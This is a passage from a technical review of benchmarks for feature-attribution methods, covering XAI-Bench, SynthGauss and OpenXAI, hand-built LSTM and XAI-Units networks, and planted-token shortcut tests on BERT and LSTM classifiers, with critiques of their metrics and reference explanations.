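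One possible reason, which the paper does not discuss, is that the software ranks features by signed score. The order would then run from most positive to most negative, so effects would shrink towards the middle and then grow again. Even perfect attributions would average about one half on data that are symmetric around zero.

Later results give more reason to distrust the monotonicity score. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) used XAI-Bench to test a form of integrated gradients that constructs its own baseline and path for each row. This method came first on faithfulness and ROAR. Kernel SHAP agreed best with the true Shapley values (0.901) but had the lowest monotonicity (0.435), below that of random scores (0.458). *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on models that process documents, found no correlation between monotonicity and the other faithfulness scores.

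Zhuo and Ge also show how much the baseline matters in this suite. Ordinary integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros scored 0.714 on GT-Shapley and 0.349 on faithfulness. A version that averages over baselines drawn from the data scored 0.814 on GT-Shapley and 0.596 on faithfulness.

### Rising correlation and simulated wine

Because the designer sets the covariance, XAI-Bench can change the correlation between features while keeping everything else fixed. Faithfulness generally fell as the correlation rose. On the linear data, LIME lost up to about 90% of its score when the correlation reached 0.99. MAPLE's scores stayed fairly stable on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant data, though it did much worse on a decision tree than on the other models. With linear regression, most methods' scores didn't drop much until the correlation passed 0.75.

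Liu and colleagues present this as a failure that synthetic data can expose, which is partly true for methods that assume independence. But the quantity that the score compares attributions against also changes with correlation. With independent features and a linear model, the output changes used in the score match the SHAP values in size. At a correlation of 0.99, the other four features predict the fifth to within about 0.11 standard deviations. Faithfulness then depends on the effect of the small part they don't predict, so a method can describe the model as accurately as before and still score lower.

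The suite can also imitate real data. Liu and colleagues computed the covariance of the 11 chemical measurements in a wine dataset, drew artificial wines from a Gaussian with that covariance, and gave each a quality rating based on the most similar real wines. They then scored the methods on a decision tree.

| Method | GT-Shapley | Faithfulness | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.945 | 0.528 | 0.549 |
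| SHAP | 0.825 | 0.534 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 0.368 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE | 0.685 | 0.034 | 0.818 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | −0.007 | 0.698 |

SHAPR is nearly perfect by the first score and worse than random by the last, while MAPLE is best on ROAR (remove-and-retrain) and close to random on faithfulness. Someone choosing a method for wine data would pick a different one depending on the column they used. Part of this disagreement may arise because ROAR is usually less reliable when features are correlated.

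To check that the synthetic wines resemble the real ones, the team trained models on each and compared the models' explanations of the same real wines. The mean squared difference was at most 0.052, against 1.988 for random explanations. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2. The 1.988 therefore follows from how the random explanations were made and doesn't show how large the real attributions are. The team says there is almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real datasets, and recommends trials with people before anyone relies on a method.

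The suite remains in use. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses its linear, nonlinear and piecewise Gaussian data to compare LIME and SHAP with networks that produce their own explanations. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026) extends the Gaussian construction to data that vary in space and time, and includes heavy-tailed features made by transforming Gaussian ones. It provides references for filling in hidden values with the plain mean and with the mean given the visible values, and computes exact Shapley values for up to 12 units. Filling in a mean is simpler than averaging the output over a whole distribution, but the two can give different Shapley values for a nonlinear model.

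### SynthGauss and its theorem

Agarwal and colleagues object that a model trained on XAI-Bench's data may rely on stand-in columns, like the annual figures in the loan table. That would make a reference taken from the formula unreliable, but XAI-Bench computes its Shapley values from the trained model's outputs, so its reference changes with what the model learns.

Their own generator, SynthGauss, is meant to guarantee that an accurate model uses the right features. It works as follows, with the published settings of 20 features and 10 clusters:

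1. Place the centre of each cluster on its own axis, six units from the origin. The first centre is (6, 0, 0, …), the second (0, 6, 0, …), and so on.
2. Draw rows around each centre from a Gaussian whose covariance is the identity matrix, so that the features are independent within the cluster.
3. For each cluster $k$, draw a mask $m_k$ of zeros and ones, with a 25% chance of a one for each feature, and a list of weights $w_k$ between −1 and 1.
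4. Compute each row's label from the weighted sum of the features that the mask keeps, $(m_k \odot w_k)\cdot x$, using a function such as a sigmoid.

The mask is the reference attribution for every row in the cluster. On average it contains five features.

Theorem 1 assumes that a dataset's features are independent and that its clusters are well separated, with distances between clusters much larger than distances within them. It also assumes that each cluster has one correct explanation, a set of features with a clear order of importance that determines the labels. The theorem concludes that the most accurate model trained on such data will adhere to the correct explanation in every cluster.

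The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the most accurate model's top features in some cluster differ from those of the labelling process. One could then supposedly construct a more accurate model that uses the right features, which is impossible. The proof includes no argument for why the second model would be more accurate. It also assumes that a model has a definite list of top features, although attribution methods disagree about which features those are.

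For example, SynthGauss can generate a cluster A centred on (6, 0, 0) and a cluster B centred on (0, 6, 0), with a mask that keeps only $x_3$ in both and weights of opposite sign. The label is then 1 in A when $x_3$ is positive, and 1 in B when $x_3$ is negative. A model that uses only $x_3$ is right half the time. To do better, it must also use $x_1$ and $x_2$, the only features that distinguish the clusters. A model that checks whether $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ and then applies the right rule is almost never wrong. The most accurate model therefore depends on two features that are marked irrelevant in the reference.

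The features here are independent within each cluster but not across the whole dataset, because a row with $x_1$ near 6 has $x_2$ near 0. If the theorem is read as assuming independence across the whole dataset, it excludes SynthGauss's own data and still fails. Suppose $x_1$ is near 0 or near 6 at random, independently of $x_3$, and determines which rule applies. All the features are then independent, but the best model still needs $x_1$, which has the same role as the switch feature in the L2X data.

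In such cases, the mask is a fair reference for methods based on a row's immediate surroundings, but not always for methods that compare rows in different clusters. A small change to $x_1$ keeps a row in its cluster, so a gradient credits $x_3$ alone and matches the mask. Between the rows (6, 0, 1) in A and (0, 6, 1) in B, the label changes from 1 to 0 but $x_3$ stays the same. Shapley values and integrated gradients that compare these two rows must therefore give all the credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$.

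The separation between clusters is also modest by the theorem's standard. In 20 dimensions, two rows from the same cluster are typically about 6.3 units apart, and two rows from different clusters about 10.6. A model can still tell the clusters apart almost perfectly, but a method such as LIME or SHAP may sample points that belong to no cluster. Finally, the theorem covers only the most accurate model, not less accurate ones. OpenXAI's neural network labels 90% of the synthetic test rows correctly, and its logistic regression labels 82% correctly.

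### Logistic-regression weights as the reference

OpenXAI's published tables use the coefficients of the logistic regression as the ground-truth explanations, not the masks, according to an appendix. The results on the synthetic data confirm this, because the gradient and integrated gradients score 1.000 on all six measures of agreement. A logistic regression has one list of weights for the whole dataset, so its gradient could not match ten different random masks. OpenXAI does not report agreement scores against any reference for the neural network trained on the same data, although the masks could have served as one.

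The six measures come from the survey by Krishna and colleagues on disagreement between methods. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $K$ features that two attributions have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same rank, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Rank correlation compares the two rankings as a whole, and pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both attributions rank in the same order. OpenXAI combines the first four over all values of $K$.

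The table gives rank correlations for logistic regressions on three real datasets, along with PGI, which measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked features are perturbed slightly (higher is better).

| Method | Diabetes: rank correlation | PGI | Heart study: rank correlation | PGI | Give Me Some Credit: rank correlation | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.021 | 1.000 | 0.042 | 1.000 | 0.024 |
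| LIME | 0.986 | 0.021 | 0.991 | 0.042 | 0.920 | 0.024 |
| Gradient times input | −0.047 | 0.015 | 0.280 | 0.029 | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| SHAP | −0.047 | 0.015 | 0.208 | 0.029 | −0.053 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | −0.076 | 0.013 | −0.013 | 0.025 | −0.006 | 0.009 |

Taken at face value, SHAP knows almost nothing about a logistic regression, one of the simplest models there is. The reference explains this, because it favours gradients by construction. If the model's output is the probability $p$, then

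$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every feature in a row, so the gradient ranks the features exactly as the weights do. SmoothGrad averages such gradients and gives the same order. Integrated gradients would normally give a different order because of its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, but OpenXAI omits that factor. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's coefficients for a linear function are proportional to the gradient, although poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

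SHAP and gradient times input take the row's values into account. In the lender example, the weights are 0.02 for income, −0.03 for debt and −0.5 for bankruptcies. For an applicant with an income of 100, average debt and no bankruptcies, income raises the score by 1.00 relative to the average, debt leaves it unchanged and the lack of bankruptcies raises it by 0.05. Ranking the features by the size of their weights puts bankruptcies first, even though this applicant has never had one. OpenXAI rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, which would change the order of the weights, but the order would still be the same for every applicant.

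Rawal and colleagues criticise the reference because explanations that never change from row to row score well against it. They add that the agreement measures ignore the size of the weights. With two positive weights, an explanation that ranks the first feature higher gets the same scores whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes another attribution method, ran OpenXAI's pretrained models but did not report the official scores for this reason. In its own comparison, LIME and the gradient gave the same importances whatever the row's values were.

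*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that the weights show the true direction and order of the features' effects, though not the amounts, because the logistic function always rises with its input. This supports using the weights as the reference when the question is which feature would move the output most if raised by one unit, but not when the question is why a particular applicant's score differs from a typical one. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) instead uses the log-odds terms, which Akhavan Rahnama also accepts as a reference. This choice also favours one method, since gradient times input gives exactly these terms when applied to the log-odds.

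Gradients and LIME also lead on PGI, which needs no reference, but this may not independently confirm the ranking. OpenXAI changes the values only slightly, and the effect of a slight change on a logistic regression depends on the weights. Rawal and colleagues warn that such measures may be biased toward particular methods. The lead is also less secure on neural networks, where gradient times input (0.065) and SHAP (0.063) had higher PGI than the gradient (0.056) on the German Credit data.

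The gradient's reported weakness on sign agreement is probably an artefact. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LIME beats it by 62% on average. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loans, the gradient scored 0.469 and LIME 0.929. By the formula above, the signs in a logistic regression's gradient all match those of the weights, or are all reversed if the gradient is taken for the probability of the other class. A score of 0.469, where the maximum appears to be 0.957, therefore means that the signs were reversed in about half the rows. The most likely cause is that the software took the gradient of the probability of whichever class the model predicted. On the synthetic data and the three datasets in the table, the gradient's sign agreement is a perfect 1.000.

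Lee and colleagues generalize from both suites. Because many different models can fit the same data equally well (the Rashomon effect), they argue that reference attributions derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the benchmark pairs the data with a model built by hand. This argument applies fully to SynthGauss's masks, but less to XAI-Bench's Shapley values and OpenXAI's regression weights, which come from the trained model. Those are open to dispute mainly because each assumes a particular definition of what an attribution should measure.

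## Models built by hand so that their workings are known

A trained network can reach perfect accuracy without using the features its designer intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge should both matter. The network they trained reached 100% accuracy on the training images while ignoring the centre.

Some researchers set a network's weights by hand so that they know the rule it follows. If an attribution then credits a feature that the rule ignores, the attribution method is wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that, because developers usually present an attribution method as suitable for a broad class of models, one failure on a network in that class refutes the claim, but a pass is little evidence that the method works on other networks. Their network counts coloured pixels, and they built it from the ordinary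 parts of an image classifier (17 layers and 675,033 weights) so that it would belong to the class.

### Classifiers generated from formulas

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates classifiers that come with their own reference explanations. The generator for tables, SENECA-RC, builds a polynomial that may also contain sines and cosines. According to Akhavan Rahnama, SENECA-RC computes the reference explanation for a row by finding the closest point on the decision boundary, then taking the polynomial's derivative with respect to each feature at that point. Guidotti has other procedures for rules, image heatmaps and text.

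For example, let the classifier output 1 when $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ exceeds 1, so that the boundary is a circle. The rows (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) are in different classes, but the closest boundary point to both is (0.6, 0.8), so both get the reference (1.2, 1.6). The reference indicates which feature matters more for crossing the boundary, but not how the row got its score. In the first row, the two features contribute 9 and 16 to the polynomial, relative to a baseline of zeros.

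Akhavan Rahnama notes that the blame problem applies to models trained on SENECA-RC's data. Using the polynomial itself as the classifier avoids this problem, but a polynomial has no layers, so it cannot be used to test methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Networks that count letters and match brackets

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built four LSTM networks that read strings of symbols. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, with gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves it.

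The simplest of the four tests whether a string has more a's than b's. It has one memory cell. Each a adds tanh(0.5), or 0.462, to the cell, and each b subtracts the same amount. The output is the tanh of the total, and an output above 0.216 means "yes". The string "aab" leaves 0.462 in the cell and gives an output of 0.432. The weights determine the following scores.

| Method | Each a | The b |
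|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | +0.432 | −0.432 |
| Gradient times input | +0.320 | −0.320 |
| Ablation | +0.432 | −0.296 |
| Gradient, summed over the symbol's vector | 0 | 0 |

Hao expected scores of roughly equal size with opposite signs, and counts only the first two methods as fully successful on this task. The ablation scores are nevertheless exact. Removing the b raises the output by only 0.296 because tanh flattens as the total grows. The gradient scores are zero because Hao adds the entries of each symbol's gradient. Each symbol is a vector with one entry for a and one for b, and the two slopes, +0.320 and −0.320, cancel. Taking the length of the gradient vector instead would give every symbol 0.45, which shows that the symbols are equally important but not the direction of their effects.

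Relevance propagation has a more serious problem here because it distributes credit in proportion to the values inside the network. In "aabbb" the counter returns to zero after four symbols, so no credit reaches those four and only the last b gets a score. Hao tested this by loosening the gates slightly, so that the counter ended near zero instead of at zero. The share of test strings with a blank stretch like this fell from 99.8% to 22.0%, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

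Two of the other networks detect whether a string contains an a followed later by a b, or any of three similar pairs. One keeps seven counters, while the other simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, and rewrites its memory at every symbol. The two networks classify every string identically. Hao took 100 strings that contained a pair and repeatedly deleted the symbol with the highest score until no pair was left. The table gives the average share of the string deleted, so lower is better.

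| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Ablation | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients is nearly optimal on one network and nearly random on the other, although both give the same answers. This is consistent with Sundararajan and colleagues' proof that the method gives equal attributions for networks that compute the same function, because these two networks agree only on real strings, and integrated gradients also evaluates them at points between a symbol and the zero vector. Attributions differed visibly even among three versions of the counter network whose step sizes differed by less than 0.001.

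Ablation fails on the automaton network for another reason. Replacing a symbol with zeros wipes the memory, so the network treats the next symbol as the start of a new string. Deleting the symbol would avoid this, since any shorter string is still a valid input.

Some of the errors that Hao reports are disagreements about how to assign credit. In "aacb", ablation on the counter network gives both a's a score of zero because either one is enough to form the pair with b. Zero is the correct result for ablation here, as in the OR case.

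The fourth network reads a sequence of brackets, keeps the unclosed ones in a stack, and predicts which closing bracket must come next. Its units are so saturated (pushed to the flat ends of their curves) that every gradient-based method returns zeros. Relevance propagation, which failed on counting, correctly highlights the matching bracket.

### Addition and subtraction

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained their networks, but on tasks so simple that the networks were likely to learn them correctly. The input is a sequence of random numbers, two of which appear in a separate row. Depending on the task, the network must add those two or subtract the second from the first. For each task, they trained 50 LSTMs with one memory cell each. The mean squared error stayed below 0.0001, even on sequences longer than any in training.

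The reference gives each of the two numbers its own value, with a minus sign for the second in subtraction, and gives everything else zero. Four methods were almost perfect on addition, with correlations above 0.999, but their results differed on subtraction.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
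| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| Ablation | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |

Subtraction is harder because the network has to keep track of which number came first. Ablation removes one of the two numbers, and the training data had no sequences with only one number, so Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks' outputs on such sequences are unreliable. Contextual decomposition splits each value in the LSTM into a part due to a chosen input and a part due to the rest. It relies on a linear approximation that may be inaccurate when the gates saturate.

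An LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, and relevance propagation must divide the credit between them. It succeeded only with the rule that gives all the credit to the signal. Three rules that gave the gate a share did badly on both tasks. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, justify the successful rule by expanding the product around the nearest point where it is zero. The signal is zero at that point and the gate is unchanged, so the gate's term in the expansion is zero. That point is a choice of baseline, and it suits a task in which the reference credits only the numbers.

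Arras and colleagues regard their test as necessary but not sufficient, but their experiment on film reviews suggests that it may not even be necessary. They took reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly and deleted the words each method ranked highest. They then scored the method by the accuracy lost, on a scale where random deletion is 0 and a form of ablation is 100. Contextual decomposition scored 92 although it had failed at subtraction, while gradient times input had passed but scored 66. However, deletion tests favour methods that resemble ablation.

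### Compiled transformers

Current language models are transformers, and a small programming language called RASP describes computations that transformers can perform. The compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in *Tracr* (2023) turns a RASP program into transformer weights, so nobody has to set them one by one. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Lindner and colleagues argued that the compiled models can be used to check whether explanations from other tools are correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections, one of 121 programs and one of 86. The smaller collection includes models trained to be more realistic while still responding to interventions as the program would.

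No one appears to have used these models to test input attribution. They would partly suit it, because the program shows which tokens can affect the output, but it does not show how much credit each token should get. The attention in Tracr's models is also all-or-nothing, so gradient methods could find only zero gradients, as in Hao's bracket network. *Tracr* warns that results on compiled models do not necessarily generalise to real ones.

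### Unit tests for tables

Lee and colleagues apply the idea to tabular data in XAI-Units, a package that pairs synthetic datasets with small hand-built networks. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test does in software. Each dataset has ten features, except the one for conflicting features, which has ten more that cancel the first ten. The researchers scored seven attribution methods on 1,000 test rows in each of five trials. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 100 units on each dataset.

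The table gives the mean squared error against the reference for three of the units. The last row gives the network's error in predicting the output.

| Method | Conflict, built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, built | Interaction, trained | AND, built | AND, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
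| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| Network's error | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

In the conflict unit, a yes/no feature $c$ cancels the effect of a number $x$. Lee and colleagues compare this to a patient whose normal temperature means little because of a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug. A simplified network with this behaviour has one hidden unit,

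$$\text{ReLU}(x - 1000c),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Without the drug ($c = 0$), a row with $x = 3$ gives 3. With it ($c = 1$), the unit receives −997 and gives 0.

The reference explains the row (3, 1) by first removing $c$, which raises the output from 0 to 3, and then removing $x$, which lowers it back to 0. So $c$ gets −3 and $x$ gets +3. The Shapley value averages both orders of removal and gives −1.5 and +1.5. Integrated gradients moves both features from zero together. The unit's input is negative along that line, so the slope is zero and both features get 0.

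The squared error per feature is then 2.25 for the Shapley value and 9 for integrated gradients, a ratio of one quarter. The published errors, 0.055 and 0.175, have a ratio of just under one third. The Shapley value's error is only a matter of convention, but the zeros would mislead a reader into concluding that the drug made no difference.

In the interaction unit, $c$ sets the weight of $x$, and the reference gives the whole output to $x$. Exact Shapley values cannot match this, as the earlier example with weights of 2 and 5 showed. Integrated gradients matches it perfectly, which is more surprising. On the formula $2x + 3xc$, which computes the same rule, integrated gradients gives 3.5 to $x$ and 1.5 to $c$, the same as the Shapley values. The perfect score must therefore come from how the hand-built network behaves when $c$ is between 0 and 1, even though no row has such a value.

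The pertinent-negative unit tests whether methods account for meaningful zeros, such as a heart rate of zero. When certain yes/no features are 0, a multiplier changes the output. Lee and colleagues say that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score. But their published formula for the reference sets the feature to 0 and records the change in output, so the reference is 0 whenever the feature is already 0. Four methods and one version of LIME scored 0.000 on this test with the hand-built network. These scores show that the methods use the same baseline as the reference, but they don't show that the methods detect meaningful zeros.

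### Two estimates of the same Shapley values

Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them on AND needs another explanation. The exact Shapley values for AND equal the reference, so both methods' errors come entirely from estimation. Kernel SHAP's error of 0.355 is also very large. Always returning zeros would give an error of about 0.09 if each feature is true half the time.

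Lee and colleagues do not report how many times each method could run the model, but the scores give some indication. By direct calculation, sampling $n$ random orders of the features gives an expected error of about $0.31/n$ on this unit, so an error of 0.010 corresponds to roughly 30 orders, or 300 runs of the model per row.

Kernel SHAP would be exact if it ran the model on all 1,024 subsets of the ten features, so it must have used far fewer. It was exact on a plain weighted sum, but a sum requires only about ten suitable subsets. The small number of model runs is therefore the most likely cause of the gap, though the scores cannot confirm it. Lee and colleagues note that Shapley sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods in the package's text test, which also suggests that the number of runs was unequal. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues found a similar gap between the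 two estimators on Boolean formulas. A fair comparison requires the same number of model runs for each estimator.

### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

Hand-built networks are open to the objection that nobody uses them, and Lee and colleagues concede that success or failure on them may not predict performance elsewhere. On the interaction unit, the errors of Shapley sampling, Kernel SHAP and LIME hardly change between the built and the trained network. The errors of integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input rise from zero on the built network to between 0.084 and 0.124 on the trained one, where Shapley sampling becomes the best method. The first three methods run the model only with $c$ at 0 or 1, where both networks follow roughly the same rule. The gradient-based methods also depend on the slopes around and between those values, and the builder of a network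 can choose those slopes freely.

The results for AND and OR show how arbitrary that choice can be. Each rule is the other with true and false swapped, so they should be equally hard for an attribution method. Gradient times input had an error of 0.094 on the hand-built AND network and 3.287 on the hand-built OR network. Its error was 0.066 on both trained networks.

For conflicting features, the gradient-based methods do better on the trained network. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the conflict over many units, so the gradients are seldom all zero at once. If so, the failure of integrated gradients in the example above is a real weakness, but it would matter less often than the hand-built network suggests.

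The reference for the trained networks still comes from the formula, so it is again unclear whether an error comes from the network or the attribution method. The trained conflict network's prediction error was 0.160, more than twice the attribution error of integrated gradients on it. Even a tiny prediction error can matter. The AND reference compares every false row with the all-true row, one of 1,024 possible rows. A network could get only that row wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time, yet every attribution that uses it as the baseline would be wrong. This may be why integrated gradients and Shapley sampling have almost the same error on the trained AND network.

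Hand-built networks are most clearly useful for finding faults in software. One of the XAI-Units networks is a classifier in which some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities using only the differences between the scores, so these features have no effect on the prediction and should get no credit. Integrated gradients, Shapley sampling and the other methods gave them none, but the Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9.

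The paper that introduced DeepLIFT recommends explaining the raw scores and then subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. If a feature adds 2 to the score of each of three classes, its average is 2, and subtracting that leaves zero. Lee and colleagues found that Captum did the reverse, subtracting the average when explaining probabilities but not when explaining raw scores. Explaining the raw scores without the subtraction cut the error to 0.991, and adding the subtraction cut it to 0.000. On the trained version of the classifier, the faulty procedure had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark with only trained networks would probably not have revealed the fault.

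## Text classifiers trained on planted tokens

A hand-built network follows a known rule but has little in common with the classifiers people use. Planting a token in the training data is more realistic, but leaves the researcher less certain of how the network works. The researcher adds an artificial token to real texts, makes the label depend on it, and trains a standard network. If the network then uses the token to label new texts, the researcher knows one thing it relies on, though not everything.

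Such a cue is a shortcut, and finding shortcuts is one of the main practical uses of attribution on text. Classifiers also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. For example, film-review classifiers largely ignore the wording of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

### Six steps and one review

Bastings and colleagues at Google Research describe the procedure in six steps. For example, the dataset might contain the review "the cast is wonderful", labeled positive.

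1. Choose a type of shortcut. In this example it is an ordered pair of artificial tokens, "zeroa" and "onea". The label is negative if "zeroa" comes first and positive if "onea" does.
2. Build the data. Copy the review, pick an order at random, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label to match. The copy "the zeroa cast is onea wonderful" gets a negative label, despite its wording. Add enough copies of this kind to make the dataset 20% larger, and make a separate test set that contains nothing else.
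3. Train two networks of the same design, one on the original data and one on the enlarged data. They should do about equally well on unmodified test reviews.
4. Verify that the second network uses the shortcut.
5. Run an attribution method on the second network and rank the tokens in each test review by score.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

The team tested three shortcuts. With a single token, the presence of one artificial token determines the label. With a token in context, that token determines the label only if a second artificial token, the context token, also appears. With an ordered pair, the label depends on the order of two artificial tokens. The two-token versions imitate cues like "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means little and the order matters.

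For both two-token shortcuts, the team also inserted only one of the tokens into some of the original texts and left their labels unchanged. For example, "The zeroa cast is wonderful" stays positive. Training on these texts discourages the network from reacting to one token alone.

Each shortcut was applied to three datasets. SST2 has film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB has film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity has Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. A BERT classifier and an LSTM were trained for each of the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset.

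Step 4 has two checks. The network trained on the enlarged data should label nearly all of the synthetic test set correctly, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. The network trained on the original data should do no better than chance, and all of these networks scored 50%. The shortcuts lowered average accuracy on the unmodified test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

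The design almost guarantees the 50% result. The order of the tokens, and so the label, is random, so nothing else in the text predicts the label. This makes the first check strong, because a network could not reach 99.7% without using at least one planted token.

### Precision, mean rank and the results

Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ tokens in a ranking that are planted tokens, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. For a test set $D$,

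$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}.$$

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks the example's tokens as "onea", "wonderful", "zeroa", "cast" and so on, its precision at 2 is ½ and its rank is 3. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

The table gives precision for the main methods. Integrated gradients uses the mask token as its baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

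| Network and method | SST2, single | SST2, context | SST2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair | Toxicity, single | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT: gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| BERT: gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
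| BERT: integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BERT: LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LSTM: gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM: gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
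| LSTM: LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| LSTM: random order | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the simplest method here. It is the best overall for BERT, although LIME does about as well on single tokens, but it is close to the worst for the LSTM. Its precision on the LSTM is near one half on all six two-token datasets, as one would expect if it usually finds one planted token and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry each layer's input past that layer unchanged, but they did not test this.

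An attribution method that succeeds on an easy shortcut may fail on a harder one. Gradient times input is perfect on single-token shortcuts for the LSTM but falls to 0.35 on IMDB when the shortcut needs a context token. Testing only single-token shortcuts would have made it look like a good choice.

A method's settings matter about as much as the choice of method. For BERT, integrated gradients found the single planted token in IMDB with a precision of 0.59 when the baseline was all zeros, 0.99 when it was the mask token and 0.28 when it was the padding token. On SST2, the padding token did best, at 0.79. With the mask token as baseline, precision on single tokens in Toxicity fell from 0.70 to 0.28 when the method explained the predicted probability instead of the logit. Raising the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little.

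Increasing the number of altered copies LIME used for each text from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision for BERT from 0.67 to 0.98 on single tokens in Toxicity, and from 0.44 to 0.70 on ordered pairs in IMDB. A further increase to 3,000 helped only slightly. The choice of token to replace deleted words also mattered. On SST2 with a context token, LIME scored 0.88 with the "unknown word" token and 0.62 with the mask token, probably because only the first of these appears during BERT's fine-tuning.

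### The mean of a gradient

An earlier, related test gave much worse results. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) altered 30% of the SST training reviews, adding "dragon" to positive ones and "lizard" to negative ones. They fine-tuned BERT on the altered data and counted how often the planted word ranked first. It did so in 12.1% of cases with the gradient and 13.5% with integrated gradients. They had reduced each token's vector to its mean so that the score kept a sign.

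Bastings and colleagues attribute these results to the mean. Their table partly supports this, since switching from the norm to the mean lowers BERT's precision on single tokens in SST2 from 0.99 to 0.41. But 0.41 is still well above 0.12, and another difference between the experiments may explain the rest of the gap. "Dragon" and "lizard" always matched the review's existing sentiment, so the network could still predict the label from words like "wonderful", and Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe no check that it relied on the planted word.

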